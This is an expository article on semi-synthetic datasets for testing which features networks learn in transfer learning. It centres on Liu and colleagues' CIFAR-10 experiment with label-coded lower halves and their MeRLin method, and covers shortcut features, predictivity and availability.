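# Semi-synthetic datasets for testing which features a network learns in transfer

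## Transfer learning, shortcut features and why a partly artificial dataset helps

Transfer learning trains a neural network on a source task, which has plentiful labelled examples, and then applies what the network learned to a target task, which has few. This helps only if the network has learned features, meaning properties of the input that it can detect, that are also useful for the target task. Experimenters can check this with a semi-synthetic dataset. They take real images or text, insert an artificial feature that reveals the source label, train a network on the result, and test whether the network relies on the artificial feature or on the real content.

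Suppose a charity wants software to recognise donated goods, but has only five hundred snapshots from its volunteers' phones. A large network trained on so few images would mostly memorise them, so the charity starts from a network trained on an online shop's million studio photographs of the same kinds of object, sorted into ten product types. If that network detects the outline of a boot, it should help the charity recognise boots in the snapshots. But if the studio used a different colour of backing paper for each product type, the network could have learned to sort the photographs by paper colour, which would not help with snapshots taken on kitchen tables.

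### Moving a network from one task to another

Transfer learning divides a network into two parts. The feature extractor, h, contains nearly all the layers and turns an input x into a vector of numbers. The head, g, is usually a single linear layer that turns the vector into a prediction, so the whole network computes g(h(x)). The source and target tasks can share the extractor, but they need separate heads if their labels differ.

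Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning Transferable Representations with a Single Target Domain*, describe the common training schemes in these terms. Pre-training starts from random weights and adjusts the extractor and a source head together to reduce L_source, the average loss (a measure of prediction error) on the source data. Fine-tuning then attaches a new, random head to the pre-trained extractor and continues training every layer on the target data. Joint training has no separate stages. It trains one extractor and both heads at once, minimising

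(1 − α)L_source + αL_target

where L_target is the average loss on the target data and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the target counts. Liu and colleagues choose α by cross-validation, that is, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. At α = 0 the objective reduces to pre-training. At α = 1 it reduces to training on the target data alone, which is the baseline that any transfer scheme has to beat.

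Linear probing, the scheme that needs the least compute, freezes the extractor and trains only a new linear head on the target data. If the extractor's output contains no information about a boot's outline, no head can recover it. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) gives this as the reason probing falls short on specialised tasks such as outlining tumours. The same limitation makes probing useful for diagnosis, since a probe's accuracy depends on what the extractor already provides. Fine-tuning can in principle learn a missing feature, but only from the small target dataset.

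Frozen extractors are still in everyday use. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, ran more than 144,000 linear probes on large pre-trained vision and language models and found that the last layer's output was often not the best input for a new head. In vision models, choosing a better layer and a better component within it improved results by up to ten percentage points. A poor probe result at the last layer therefore does not prove that the network failed to learn a feature, since the feature may be easier to read from another layer or component.

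### Transferable features and shortcut features

A transferable feature predicts the label in both the source and target tasks, while a shortcut feature predicts it in the source task but is absent or useless in the target task. In the catalogue, the boot's outline is transferable and the backing paper is a shortcut. Liu and colleagues call shortcut features "source-specific", which is arguably the better name because "shortcut" has a wider and slightly different meaning elsewhere.

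That wider use goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped scattered failures under the name "shortcut learning". One of their examples is a classifier that recognises cows on grass but fails on a cow at the beach. They sort the rules a network might learn by the tests each rule passes. An overfitting rule works only on the training images. A shortcut rule also works on new images from the same distribution but fails when the distribution changes, whereas the intended rule still works.

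Much of the research on shortcuts concerns a change of distribution within a single task. The standard example is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) records that 95% of the birds of each kind in the training set have the matching background, while the test set splits each kind evenly between water and land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A network that relies on the background therefore gives wrong answers in the task it was trained for, and a few of the training images already expose the error. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, also define spurious correlations relative to the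 task. They call a correlation spurious if it ties the label to a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way.

The backing paper predicts the correct label for every photograph in the catalogue, and for every photograph the studio will take next year under the same rule, so a network that uses it works for the shop. Relying on the paper becomes a problem only when somebody uses the extractor on pictures without it. Neither a search for misclassified source images nor a larger held-out source set would reveal this reliance. In transfer learning, a shortcut is a valid predictor in the source data that is worthless elsewhere, and nothing in that data identifies it as a shortcut.

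### Predictivity and availability

When two features can both solve the source task, predictivity and availability affect which one the network will use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses these terms. Predictivity is how accurately a feature alone predicts the label. If a task has two classes, coded as +1 and −1, and the feature has a numerical value z centred on zero, predictivity is the probability that the sign of z equals the label. Availability is how easily a given network can extract the feature, regardless of its predictivity.

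Suppose the studio sometimes runs out of the right paper, so that the colour matches the product type in 90% of photographs, while the outline identifies the type in 95%. The outline is then more predictive, so on statistical grounds alone, a classifier should give it more weight. But the paper is probably more available, because it fills half the frame with one flat colour, while recognising an outline requires combining edges from all over the image.

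Trained networks often rely on features out of proportion to how predictive they are. Hermann and colleagues drew images containing a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape carrying one feature, and trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to classify them. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network over-relied on the circle even when it was less predictive.

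Predictivity can be computed from the dataset, but availability also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network to tell stars from moons in images where the object's position also revealed the class. The network learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends both measures from synthetic to realistic datasets. It scores availability by how closely a feature lines up with the patterns the network learns fastest.

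### What ordinary datasets leave undecided

The obvious way to study transfer is to use real source and target data. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did this in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into halves A and B. They trained an eight-layer network on A, copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained on B from the start, the copied layers were general, at least with respect to B.

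Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer three and more clearly from layer four upwards. In the control runs, copying layers from a network already trained on B and retraining the rest on B also reduced accuracy at the middle layers, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another in ways that retraining did not recover. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that this effect dominated at layers three to five, and that features too specific to task A dominated at layers six and seven. A poor transfer result therefore does not by itself show that the network learned the wrong features. Even where features were too specific, the experiment identified the layer but not the property of the photographs that the layer had become tied to.

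That identification is very hard with natural data, because nobody can list all the features in a photograph that predict its label. In the catalogue, these include stitching, shadows, reflections and the typical size of the object in the frame, as well as the outline and the paper. The features are also hard to separate. Shape, texture and colour go together in real objects, and cutting away a background also alters the edge of the object in front of it. Liu and colleagues suspected that neither pre-training nor joint training favours transferable features over source-specific ones, and that success therefore depends on which kind better predicts the source labels. They thought this idea was nearly impossible to test on real datasets, because neither kind of feature is precisely defined.

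High source accuracy is compatible with either answer. A network can solve the stars-and-moons task in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). No test on similar images can distinguish them. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out accuracy. They found that such predictors could behave very differently on new kinds of data, even when the training runs differed only in random seed.

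Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, show that choosing a network by its source accuracy can lead to much lower accuracy on the target. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Weight decay raised source accuracy from 91.4% to 94.9%. But when they froze the feature extractors and probed them on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the extractor trained with weight decay reached 29.2%, while the one trained without it reached 49.7%.

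Zhang and Bottou also ran an experiment that held size constant. They trained four copies of the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, differing only in random seed, and joined their output vectors. A single wide network with the same number of parameters scored nearly as well on ImageNet, with 77.6% against 78.2% for the joined networks. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species, the wide network scored 37.3% and the joined networks 46.6%. Zhang and Bottou's definition of equivalent information fits this result. Two sets of features carry equivalent information if the best linear head on both sets together does no better than the best head on either set alone. Equivalence holds only for a particular data distribution, so features that are redundant on the source may not be redundant on the target.

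Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, take such results as evidence of a general bottleneck, in which supervised pre-training keeps the few features that reduce the source loss and drops others that duplicate them. That reading seems plausible, but the accuracies show only that the single network missed something useful, without identifying what it was.

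### Natural, synthetic and semi-synthetic data

One response is to stop using natural images. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 pictures, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and sampled training sets from them in which any pair of features could be correlated to any chosen degree. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a new decoder trained on the network's internal vectors recovered colour far better than shape, and when shape and texture both did, it recovered shape better than texture. This ranking held for two different architectures and matched how well each feature could be decoded before any training. Natural photographs could not have given such a clear result. But the pictures are less realistic. "Shape" here means one of ten drawn outlines, whereas a photographed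 boot is recognisable from a loose set of cues that no generator has specified, so the ranking of colour over shape may not carry over to photographs.

In a semi-synthetic dataset, a real photograph carries the transferable feature and only the shortcut is artificial. In the design that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, the upper half of each source image is a CIFAR-10 photograph and the lower half is a pattern that encodes the label. The experimenter knows where each feature sits and how it relates to the label, so they can remove or scramble either one and test the network again. Researchers still use similar datasets to study shortcuts within a single task. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes one that places Fashion-MNIST clothing on CIFAR-10 backgrounds and adds a cue, such as a coloured patch, that matches the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One of the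 test sets uses a probability of 0.1, which amounts to random assignment because there are ten classes. Waterbirds is a borderline case, since both the birds and the backgrounds are real and only their pairing is artificial.

The compromise has two drawbacks. First, only the inserted feature is fully known. If a network still classifies well after the experimenter removes the pattern, it has learned something from the photograph, but whether that is outline, texture or background is as unclear as in any natural dataset. Second, the inserted feature is deliberately exaggerated to make the two candidate features easy to tell apart. Such experiments can therefore show what a training scheme does when a strong shortcut is available, but not how often the source datasets used in practice contain one of comparable strength.

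## The original experiment: CIFAR-10 images with a label-coded lower half

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of subjects such as frogs, ships and trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels. Liu and colleagues randomly picked 500 training photographs, about 50 per class, as their target data and left them unaltered. They turned the other 49,500 into source data by overwriting the lower half of each with the pattern for its class. A network can solve the source task using either half of an image, but only object recognition helps it classify the target photographs.

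### Building the source images

The pattern is random noise whose average brightness depends on the class. For a photograph of class c, Liu and colleagues drew each pixel value in the lower 16 rows from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean c/10 and standard deviation 0.2, on a scale where 0 is dark and 1 is fully bright. They then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The lower half therefore averages about 0.3 in a class 3 image and about 0.7 in a class 7 image. A single pixel is weak evidence of the class, since the means of neighbouring classes are only half a standard deviation apart, but averaging all 512 pixel positions removes nearly all the noise.

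The paper's main text gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.2, but the appendix gives it a variance of 0.2, which would mean a standard deviation of about 0.45. For class 5, in the middle of the brightness scale, clamping changes about 1% of the pixels if the standard deviation is 0.2 and about 26% if it is 0.45. The main text is probably right, because it gives the variance explicitly as 0.2 squared, and it is easy to write "variance" by mistake for "standard deviation". The average still reveals the class with either value, so the conclusions probably do not depend on which is correct. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset should state which value they used.

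Liu and colleagues define anything a network extracts from the upper half as transferable and anything it extracts from the lower half as source-specific. The definition is based on position, so a patch of blue sky above a ship counts as transferable, as does the ship's funnel. This is reasonable here because the target photographs come from the same collection and contain the same kinds of sky.

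The target photographs also keep their real lower halves, which contain legs, wheels and water that no source image shows. A network trained on the source images must therefore apply what it learned from half-photographs to whole ones. A convolutional network is well suited to this because it can apply a filter learned from the upper half anywhere in the image.

### Keeping the source and target photographs apart

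Liu and colleagues kept the source and target photographs separate so that the network could not memorise target examples during source training. A large network can fit individual images by their incidental details. If the source had used all 50,000 training photographs and the target had reused 500 of them, the source would have included the upper halves of the target photographs with the same class labels. The extractor might then have classified those 500 photographs correctly from memory.

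Such an overlap would not directly inflate the final score, because the target task is scored on the separate CIFAR-10 test set. But it would make a failure harder to interpret. A target head can fit memorised vectors almost perfectly and then do badly on new photographs, and the experimenter could not tell whether the memorising happened during source training or during adaptation to the target. The overlap would also undermine Liu and colleagues' proposed remedy of withholding some target photographs and treating them as new.

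### The two control datasets

Liu and colleagues call the source dataset AB, and they made two reduced versions of it. Dataset A keeps the photographic upper half and blanks the lower half. Dataset B keeps the pattern and blanks the upper half. (The main text says that the blank half is filled with zeros and the appendix gives a constant grey, a choice that can affect the measurements.)

| Dataset | Upper half | Lower half | Use |
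|---|---|---|---|
| AB | photograph | class pattern | main source data |
| A | photograph | blank | source without the shortcut; test of the transferable feature |
| B | blank | class pattern | source without the transferable feature; test of the shortcut |
| Target | photograph | photograph | 500 images for training, the CIFAR-10 test set for testing |

A and B provide reference points for the main experiment when used as source data. A has no label-coded pattern, so a network pre-trained on it can solve the source task only by learning from the photographs. The network's accuracy after fine-tuning on the target shows roughly how much the source photographs can contribute. Liu and colleagues treat this accuracy as almost an upper bound for any method that trains on AB. The bound is not strict, because a method other than fine-tuning might get more out of the same photographs.

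B contains no photographs, so a network pre-trained on it must learn everything it can recognise in the target images from the 500 target examples. This network serves as the lower reference point.

Fine-tuning worked well after pre-training on A and poorly after pre-training on B. The success with A makes it unlikely that a poor result on AB would be due to half-photographs teaching a network too little about whole ones, or to 500 target images being too few to adapt any pre-trained network. The poor result with B makes it less likely that a good result on AB would come from some general benefit of pre-training, such as moving the weights into a range where training is easier.

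Liu and colleagues also used A and B as masked tests. After training a network on AB, they measured its accuracy on held-out images from each dataset. Accuracy on A shows how well the network classifies from the photograph alone, and accuracy on B shows how well it classifies from the pattern alone. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on either.

### Pre-training learned the pattern and nothing else

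Every run used ResNet-32, a 32-layer convolutional network. The baseline network, trained only on the 500 target photographs, reached 38% accuracy on the target test set.

Pre-training on AB produced a network with near-perfect accuracy on B and close to chance accuracy on A. It had learned the pattern but almost nothing about the objects, despite training on 49,500 half-photographs of them. Accuracy on new source images would not have revealed this.

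This is what Liu and colleagues had suspected, and their explanation is that pre-training does not use the target data. Once the network can detect the pattern, its loss is already low, and recognising the object as well would reduce it very little.

The experiment does not show why the network relied on the pattern rather than the object. The pattern is easy to extract by averaging the lower half of the image, but it is also more predictive than the photograph. It identifies the class almost every time, whereas half of a small photograph is sometimes ambiguous, so a statistically ideal classifier would also rely mainly on the pattern. The result supports the claim that pre-training can miss a transferable feature, but it is not evidence that networks rely on easy features over more predictive ones.

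Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. It started from an extractor that had learned to detect the average brightness of the lower half, which is little help in telling a frog from a truck in an ordinary photograph. The network had to learn about objects from the 500 target photographs, as if it had never been pre-trained, and it overfitted them. Liu and colleagues plot its accuracy in a bar chart but give no figure in the text, where they say only that the fine-tuned network did not generalise.

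Their evidence for overfitting comes from t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional vectors on a flat map so that similar vectors tend to stay close together. They drew one map of the extractor's output for the target training photographs and another for the test photographs. For the pre-trained network, the classes did not separate on either map. After fine-tuning, they separated on the training photographs but not on the test photographs. A t-SNE map gives only a visual impression, which depends on the method's settings, but here it agrees with the poor test accuracy.

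### Joint training learned the pattern and memorised the target

Joint training had similar accuracy on the target test set to training on the target alone, although it might be expected to do better because the target photographs contribute to the loss from the beginning. On the masked tests, joint training scored 92% on B and 46% on A.

Liu and colleagues explain this by noting that the joint loss has source and target terms that a network can reduce in unrelated ways. It can use the pattern to reduce the source term and memorise 500 photographs to reduce the target term, with different parts of the same extractor for each. In the catalogue example, the network would sort the studio photographs by backing paper and memorise the charity's snapshots. The t-SNE maps fit this explanation, because the classes separated clearly on the target training photographs and much less on the test photographs.

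Changing the weight α between the two terms is unlikely to help much. If the network can bring both terms close to zero without recognising objects, α only sets the balance between two small numbers. A badly chosen weight is also unlikely to explain the failure, because α was set by cross-validation. Liu and colleagues also prove that joint training can fail this way in a much simpler network.

Joint training scored 46% on A, far above chance, while pre-training alone scored close to chance on the same images. Joint training therefore did learn something from the upper halves, plausibly because the target photographs show the same ten classes and pass through the same extractor. The score may understate what the network had learned, since no training image had a blank lower half and the blank could have disrupted its predictions. Joint training seems to have learned part of the transferable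 feature, but too little to improve on the target-only result.

### MeRLin: testing the extractor on withheld target images

The joint loss rewards an extractor for fitting the target photographs, which it can do by memorising them. Liu and colleagues proposed rewarding it for meeting a harder requirement, that a head fitted to one part of the target data also works on another part. Their method, Meta Representation Learning (MeRLin), is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts a model according to how well an inner one does. Each round has the following steps.

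1. Split the target photographs at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Keep the extractor fixed and fit a new linear head on the training part.
3. Measure the loss of that head on the validation part, and the loss of the source head on the source data.
4. Adjust the extractor and the source head slightly to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.
5. Start again with a new split and a new target head.

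To write this as an objective, let φ stand for the weights of the extractor, θ for those of a target head and θ_s for those of the source head. The inner level finds the best head for a given extractor:

θ̂(φ) = the θ that minimises L_train(θ, φ)

The outer level chooses the extractor and the source head to minimise

L_source(θ_s, φ) + ρ · L_val(θ̂(φ), φ)

where L_train and L_val are the average losses on the two parts of the target data, and ρ sets how much the target counts. In their experiments on ordinary datasets, Liu and colleagues set ρ to 2, and they found that as ρ approached zero the results approached those of fine-tuning.

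The head θ̂(φ) depends on the extractor, so when step 4 calculates how to adjust the extractor, it has to account for how the head would change as well. In the basic version of the algorithm, the inner level takes a fixed number of gradient steps, and the calculation has to pass back through all of them, which is slow. Approximate methods can avoid some of this work, but they still need an estimate of the inverse of a large matrix of second derivatives.

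### The closed-form version

The faster version of MeRLin replaces the inner loop with ridge regression, which has an exact solution. Ridge regression finds the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Let H be a matrix with one row for each photograph in the training part and one column for each number that the extractor outputs. Let Y hold the labels, again with one row per photograph. Liu and colleagues code each label as ten numbers, 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for each of the other nine. The head minimises

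‖Hθ − Y‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives (HᵀH + λI)θ = HᵀY, in which I is the identity matrix. The solution can take either of two equivalent forms:

θ̂ = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀY = Hᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

The appendix omits the Hᵀ at the front of the second form. This must be a mistake, because the result would then have one row per photograph, while a head needs one row per feature. Code that follows the printed formula will have mismatched matrix sizes.

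The outer level then computes this head's squared error on the validation part, weights it by ρ, and adds it to the source loss. Since θ̂ is now an explicit function of H, ordinary backpropagation through θ̂ can compute the extractor's gradient in one pass.

The penalty λ also keeps the calculation stable. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the target data is 250 photographs, and a standard ResNet-32 outputs 64 numbers for each. HHᵀ is a 250-by-250 matrix of rank at most 64, so it has no inverse unless λI is added. Liu and colleagues report that without λ, training sometimes failed to converge.

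A small example shows what the validation part contributes. Suppose the charity has four labelled snapshots, two of boots (coded +1) and two of kettles (coded −1), and puts one of each in the training part and one of each in the validation part. One extractor detects outlines and outputs +1 for both boots and −1 for both kettles. Another has memorised the two training snapshots, for which it outputs +1 and −1, and outputs 0 for anything else. With λ = 0.1, ridge regression gives the head a weight of 2/(2 + 0.1), or about 0.95, for either extractor. The squared error on each training snapshot is also the same, at about 0.002, so a loss that covered only the training snapshots could not distinguish the two extractors. On each validation snapshot, the squared error is still about 0.002 for the outline extractor but 1 for the memorising extractor.

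Memorising is still possible with this split. Over many rounds, every target photograph is in the validation part at some point, and its label then helps to adjust the extractor. An extractor that had memorised all 500 photographs and gave similar vectors to those in the same class would do well on every split. So the objective alone does not guarantee that MeRLin will learn to recognise objects, and testing whether it did requires photographs outside the 500.

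### What MeRLin achieved on the same data

MeRLin trained on AB performed well on held-out images from A, so it had learned to classify from the upper half despite the label-coded pattern in the lower half. On the target test set, it beat fine-tuning and joint training by a large margin and came close to fine-tuning from A. Liu and colleagues again show these accuracies only in a bar chart. MeRLin's t-SNE map of the test photographs also separated the classes more clearly than the maps for the other schemes.

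This is the most informative comparison in the experiment, because all three schemes used the same source images, the same 500 target photographs and the same kind of network. The source photographs evidently contained enough information for good transfer, but pre-training and joint training left most of it unused. Whether the shortcut in AB harmed transfer therefore depended on the training scheme.

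The full MeRLin method needs the labelled target data while it trains on the source, so it produces an extractor for one particular target. Somebody who downloads a pre-trained network cannot use the full method, and somebody with ten target tasks would have to train ten times. Liu and colleagues also describe lighter variants. One starts from a pre-trained network and then optimises the full objective. Another drops the source term and applies only the target part of the objective to the pre-trained network. They used this second variant for the language model BERT because repeating its source training would have taken too much computation. They also report gains over fine-tuning on ordinary image and text benchmarks.

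Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the best-known meta-learning method, trains on many source tasks to produce a model that can adapt quickly to many new ones. MeRLin uses one source task and one target task, and the model is tested on the same target task it was trained for. Since there is no new task to adapt to, Liu and colleagues argue that any benefit must come from better features. They consider MeRLin closer to methods that tune hyperparameters by gradient descent on validation data.

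### Later work with similar designs

Nobody appears to have published a repetition of the AB experiment, so its figures still come only from the original runs. Repeating it would take little compute by present standards, and could settle the question about the noise and supply the accuracies missing from the text.

The nearest successor is a dataset in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021), a paper that shares authors with the 2020 work. It also joins two half-images from CIFAR-10, but side by side and without a Gaussian pattern. In its five common classes, the left half shows an object of the labelled class and the right half comes from a random photograph. In its five rare classes, the left half is blank and the right half shows the labelled object. The right half therefore does not help predict the label in the common classes, whereas in AB both halves predict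 the source label and the network can use either. A network that learned from the right half of the common images would still be better prepared for the rare classes, so the experiment tests whether a training method learns features that it does not need for classifying the common ones.

*On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation* (2021) describes a synthetic transfer problem designed so that a pre-trained network would do worse than one that starts from random weights. The CIFAR-10 object predicts the label in the source task but not in the target, so recognising the object is the source-specific feature here, whereas in AB it is the transferable one. A natural feature is therefore not inherently more transferable than an artificial one, since transferability depends on the pair of tasks.

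Later work has reused the two-level scheme more than the dataset. *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Wang and Long, 2021) adapted it to targets without labels. A source head first predicts labels for the target images. The inner level fits a target head to those predictions, and the outer level adjusts the shared extractor so that this target head also does well on the source data, where the true labels are known. A head fitted to systematically wrong predictions should do badly on the source, which leads the outer level to change the extractor. The method again computes the inner head by formula, which makes it about as fast as training two heads jointly. *BiSSL* (2024) uses a two-level objective to connect the target task with self-supervised pre-training on unlabeled source data. It gives each task its own copy of the extractor's weights, whereas MeRLin uses a single shared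 set.

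## Choosing the two features and setting their relative strength

Liu and colleagues tested a single setting, in which the shortcut almost always identified the class, filled half of every image and never indicated a different class from the photograph. Changing any of these could change the result. Anyone building a similar dataset has to choose how to combine the two features in one input, how well each predicts the label, how easily the network can extract each, how often they indicate the same class, and which control networks to train.

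### Combining the features in one image

The half-image design keeps the features in separate regions, so the experimenter can blank one without touching the other. It also keeps source images the same size as target images, but it discards half of each photograph. Stacking a whole photograph on top of a second image avoids that loss but doubles the height of the input. In both layouts, the features are easier to separate than they are with most real shortcuts. In the catalogue, for example, the backing paper touches the edge of the boot all the way round.

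A shortcut overlaid on the photograph, such as the digits some experimenters have put on ImageNet pictures, is more like a real watermark or caption. But the overlay hides part of the object, and a network might fail to recognise the object for that reason. The experimenter can easily remove the overlay for a test if they kept the original photographs. Removing the photograph and leaving only the digit is harder, because a digit has different edges on a blank background than on a picture of a dog.

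A small patch, such as a coloured box or a yellow square in a corner, leaves nearly all of the photograph visible. It suits questions about faint real-world cues, but cropping can easily remove it. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) combines several kinds of feature in one image. The network must decide whether a handwritten digit is smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour is one cue and a pattern in the rightmost column of pixels is another, and each feature has its own noise setting.

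The experimenter can also render every attribute by computer, which gives full control over both features but makes the images less realistic. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers use partly artificial datasets because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition and is easier to define in such data. By that standard, putting the two features in separate regions of the image is the safest choice for a first experiment, since a region is about as clear a definition of a feature as a photograph allows.

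### Setting predictivity in the half-image design

The lower half of a CIFAR-10 image has 16 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 1,536 values. If each value has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of all the values has a standard error of 0.2/√1,536, or about 0.005. The means of neighbouring classes are 0.1 apart, about twenty times the standard error. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean would err only if the measured mean were off by at least 0.05, nearly ten standard errors, which in practice never happens.

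Clamping the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 changes these figures for the darkest classes. Half of the values drawn for class 0 are negative, and raising them to 0 moves the class mean from 0 to 0.08. The mean of class 1 moves from 0.10 to 0.14, so the gap between the classes narrows to about 0.06. Clamping also reduces the standard deviation of the noise, to about 0.12 in class 0 and 0.15 in class 1, so the classes remain almost as separable as before. But because 0.08 rounds to 0.1, checking the code by rounding the mean to the nearest tenth will misidentify every class 0 image as class 1.

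To weaken the shortcut, the experimenter can code a smaller area and fill the rest of the lower half with something uninformative. For n independent values, and ignoring clamping, the best accuracy that a classifier can get from the patch mean is

1.8Φ(√n/4) − 0.8

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table applies this to square grey patches, which have one independent value per pixel.

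| Coded area | Independent values | Standard error of the mean | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lower half, in colour | 1,536 | 0.005 | almost 100% |
| 16 × 16 patch | 256 | 0.0125 | above 99.9% |
| 8 × 8 patch | 64 | 0.025 | 96% |
| 4 × 4 patch | 16 | 0.05 | 71% |
| 2 × 2 patch | 4 | 0.1 | 44% |

With 16 values, the standard error equals half the distance between neighbouring class means. For each of the eight middle classes, the sample mean then falls within the correct class's range 68% of the time. For classes 0 and 9, which have only one neighbour, it does so 84% of the time. The average across all ten classes is 71%.

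Reducing the shortcut from the whole lower half of the image to a 16 × 16 grey patch halves its area and cuts its number of independent values to a sixth, but hardly affects its predictivity, so any change in the network's behaviour would reflect availability. Further down the table, availability and predictivity fall together, so the experimenter could not tell which one made the network rely on the photograph. To lower predictivity alone, the experimenter can keep the pattern at full size and give some images the pattern of a wrong class.

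These two ways of weakening the code produce different kinds of error, even at the same accuracy. A small patch confuses neighboring classes. For example, a mean of 0.34 narrows the class down to 3 or 4, and the network can use the photograph to decide between them. A full-size pattern from the wrong class looks exactly like a correct one, so nothing in it signals that the photograph is needed. Raising the noise is less practical than either method. By the formula, lowering the accuracy of the full lower half to 71% takes a standard deviation of about 1.96, and clamping would then make about four-fifths of the values fully dark or fully bright.

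The photograph is a weaker predictor than the full code, since even on whole photographs Zhang and Bottou's better CIFAR-10 network reached only 94.9%. So the claim that either feature solves the source task is true of the training labels, which a large network can fit from the photographs by memorising them, but not of new images. To test which feature a network learns when both predict the labels equally well, an experimenter should first train a network on photographs alone. If it scores 80% on held-out images, they can then corrupt the code until the code also predicts 80% of labels.

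### Setting availability

Hermann and colleagues start with each feature as a single number and control its availability through what they call amplification and nesting. Amplification multiplies the number or repeats it across the input, and nesting passes it through random nonlinear layers that the network has to undo. They set predictivity separately, by changing the distance between the class averages. With noise of standard deviation 1, averages of +1.28 and −1.28 give a predictivity of 0.9.

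Amplifying a feature biased their networks towards it, much as enlarging the circle did in their drawn images. On the same data, with a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 amplified 64 times relative to a core feature of predictivity 0.9, deeper networks over-relied on the shortcut more. A dataset that balances the two features for a shallow network may therefore be unbalanced for a deep one, so experimenters should calibrate it on the architecture they intend to study.

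The same approach works on photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images and made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing the background's colour or deleting patches of it. These changes improved accuracy on birds whose background was typical of the other class. In the half-image design, the patch size controls how available a feature is.

Marty and colleagues vary the complexity of a cue instead of its size. Their pixel-column pattern comes from a bank of random patterns, and a larger bank gives the network more patterns to memorise. They predicted that the feature a network relies on would depend on the number of training images, because a complex feature has to improve prediction on enough images to outweigh its complexity. In their experiments, the preferred feature changed in the order they predicted. With few images, the network can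 rely on a simple colour cue over the digit's shape, and with more images, it relies on the shape. If the complex pattern is the most predictive feature, extra data can instead lead the network to rely on that shortcut. Changing the size of the source dataset between runs therefore also changes the relative strength of the features.

Availability can also be measured directly. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* estimates it from 500 training images in two datasets of handwritten digits, one with a colour cue and one with a patch cue. In both, the cue was more available than the digit, but a two-layer network still partly learned the digits. It followed the cue more accurately than the digit only early in training. A network can therefore partly learn a feature even when the other is more available.

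### Hermann and Lampinen's rendered features

Hermann and Lampinen used an indicator of availability that takes less computation, namely how accurately a linear decoder can recover a feature from an untrained network. Their Trifeature dataset consists of computer-drawn pictures of shapes, textures and colours. Each picture is 224 pixels square and contains one shape, which they rotated by up to 45 degrees in either direction and placed at random fully inside the frame. They made the textures distinguishable within a region of 10 by 10 pixels.

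In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. A decoder could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet. Training a network on one feature, with the other two unrelated to the label, made that feature easier to decode and the other two harder, though both could still be decoded above chance.

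When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the network always learned the one that was easier to decode before training. In some layers of AlexNet, the other feature became harder to decode than it was before training. For transfer, this means a pre-trained extractor can contain less usable information about a valid feature than one with random weights.

They also varied how often the features agreed. One feature always predicted the label, and the second matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no relation) and 0.9. The second feature was suppressed by about the same amount over most of this range, and became slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network only at 0.9. An experimenter who compared only agreement rates of 0.3 and 0.6 might wrongly conclude that agreement makes no difference, so most settings should lie near the top of the range.

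Those pictures always included a perfect predictor. To test whether a network would give up accuracy to use an easier feature, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first 16 positions carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard feature, the exclusive-or (XOR) of two positions, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Neither position alone predicts the XOR, so the network has to combine them. Hermann and Lampinen fixed the hard feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5 to 1.

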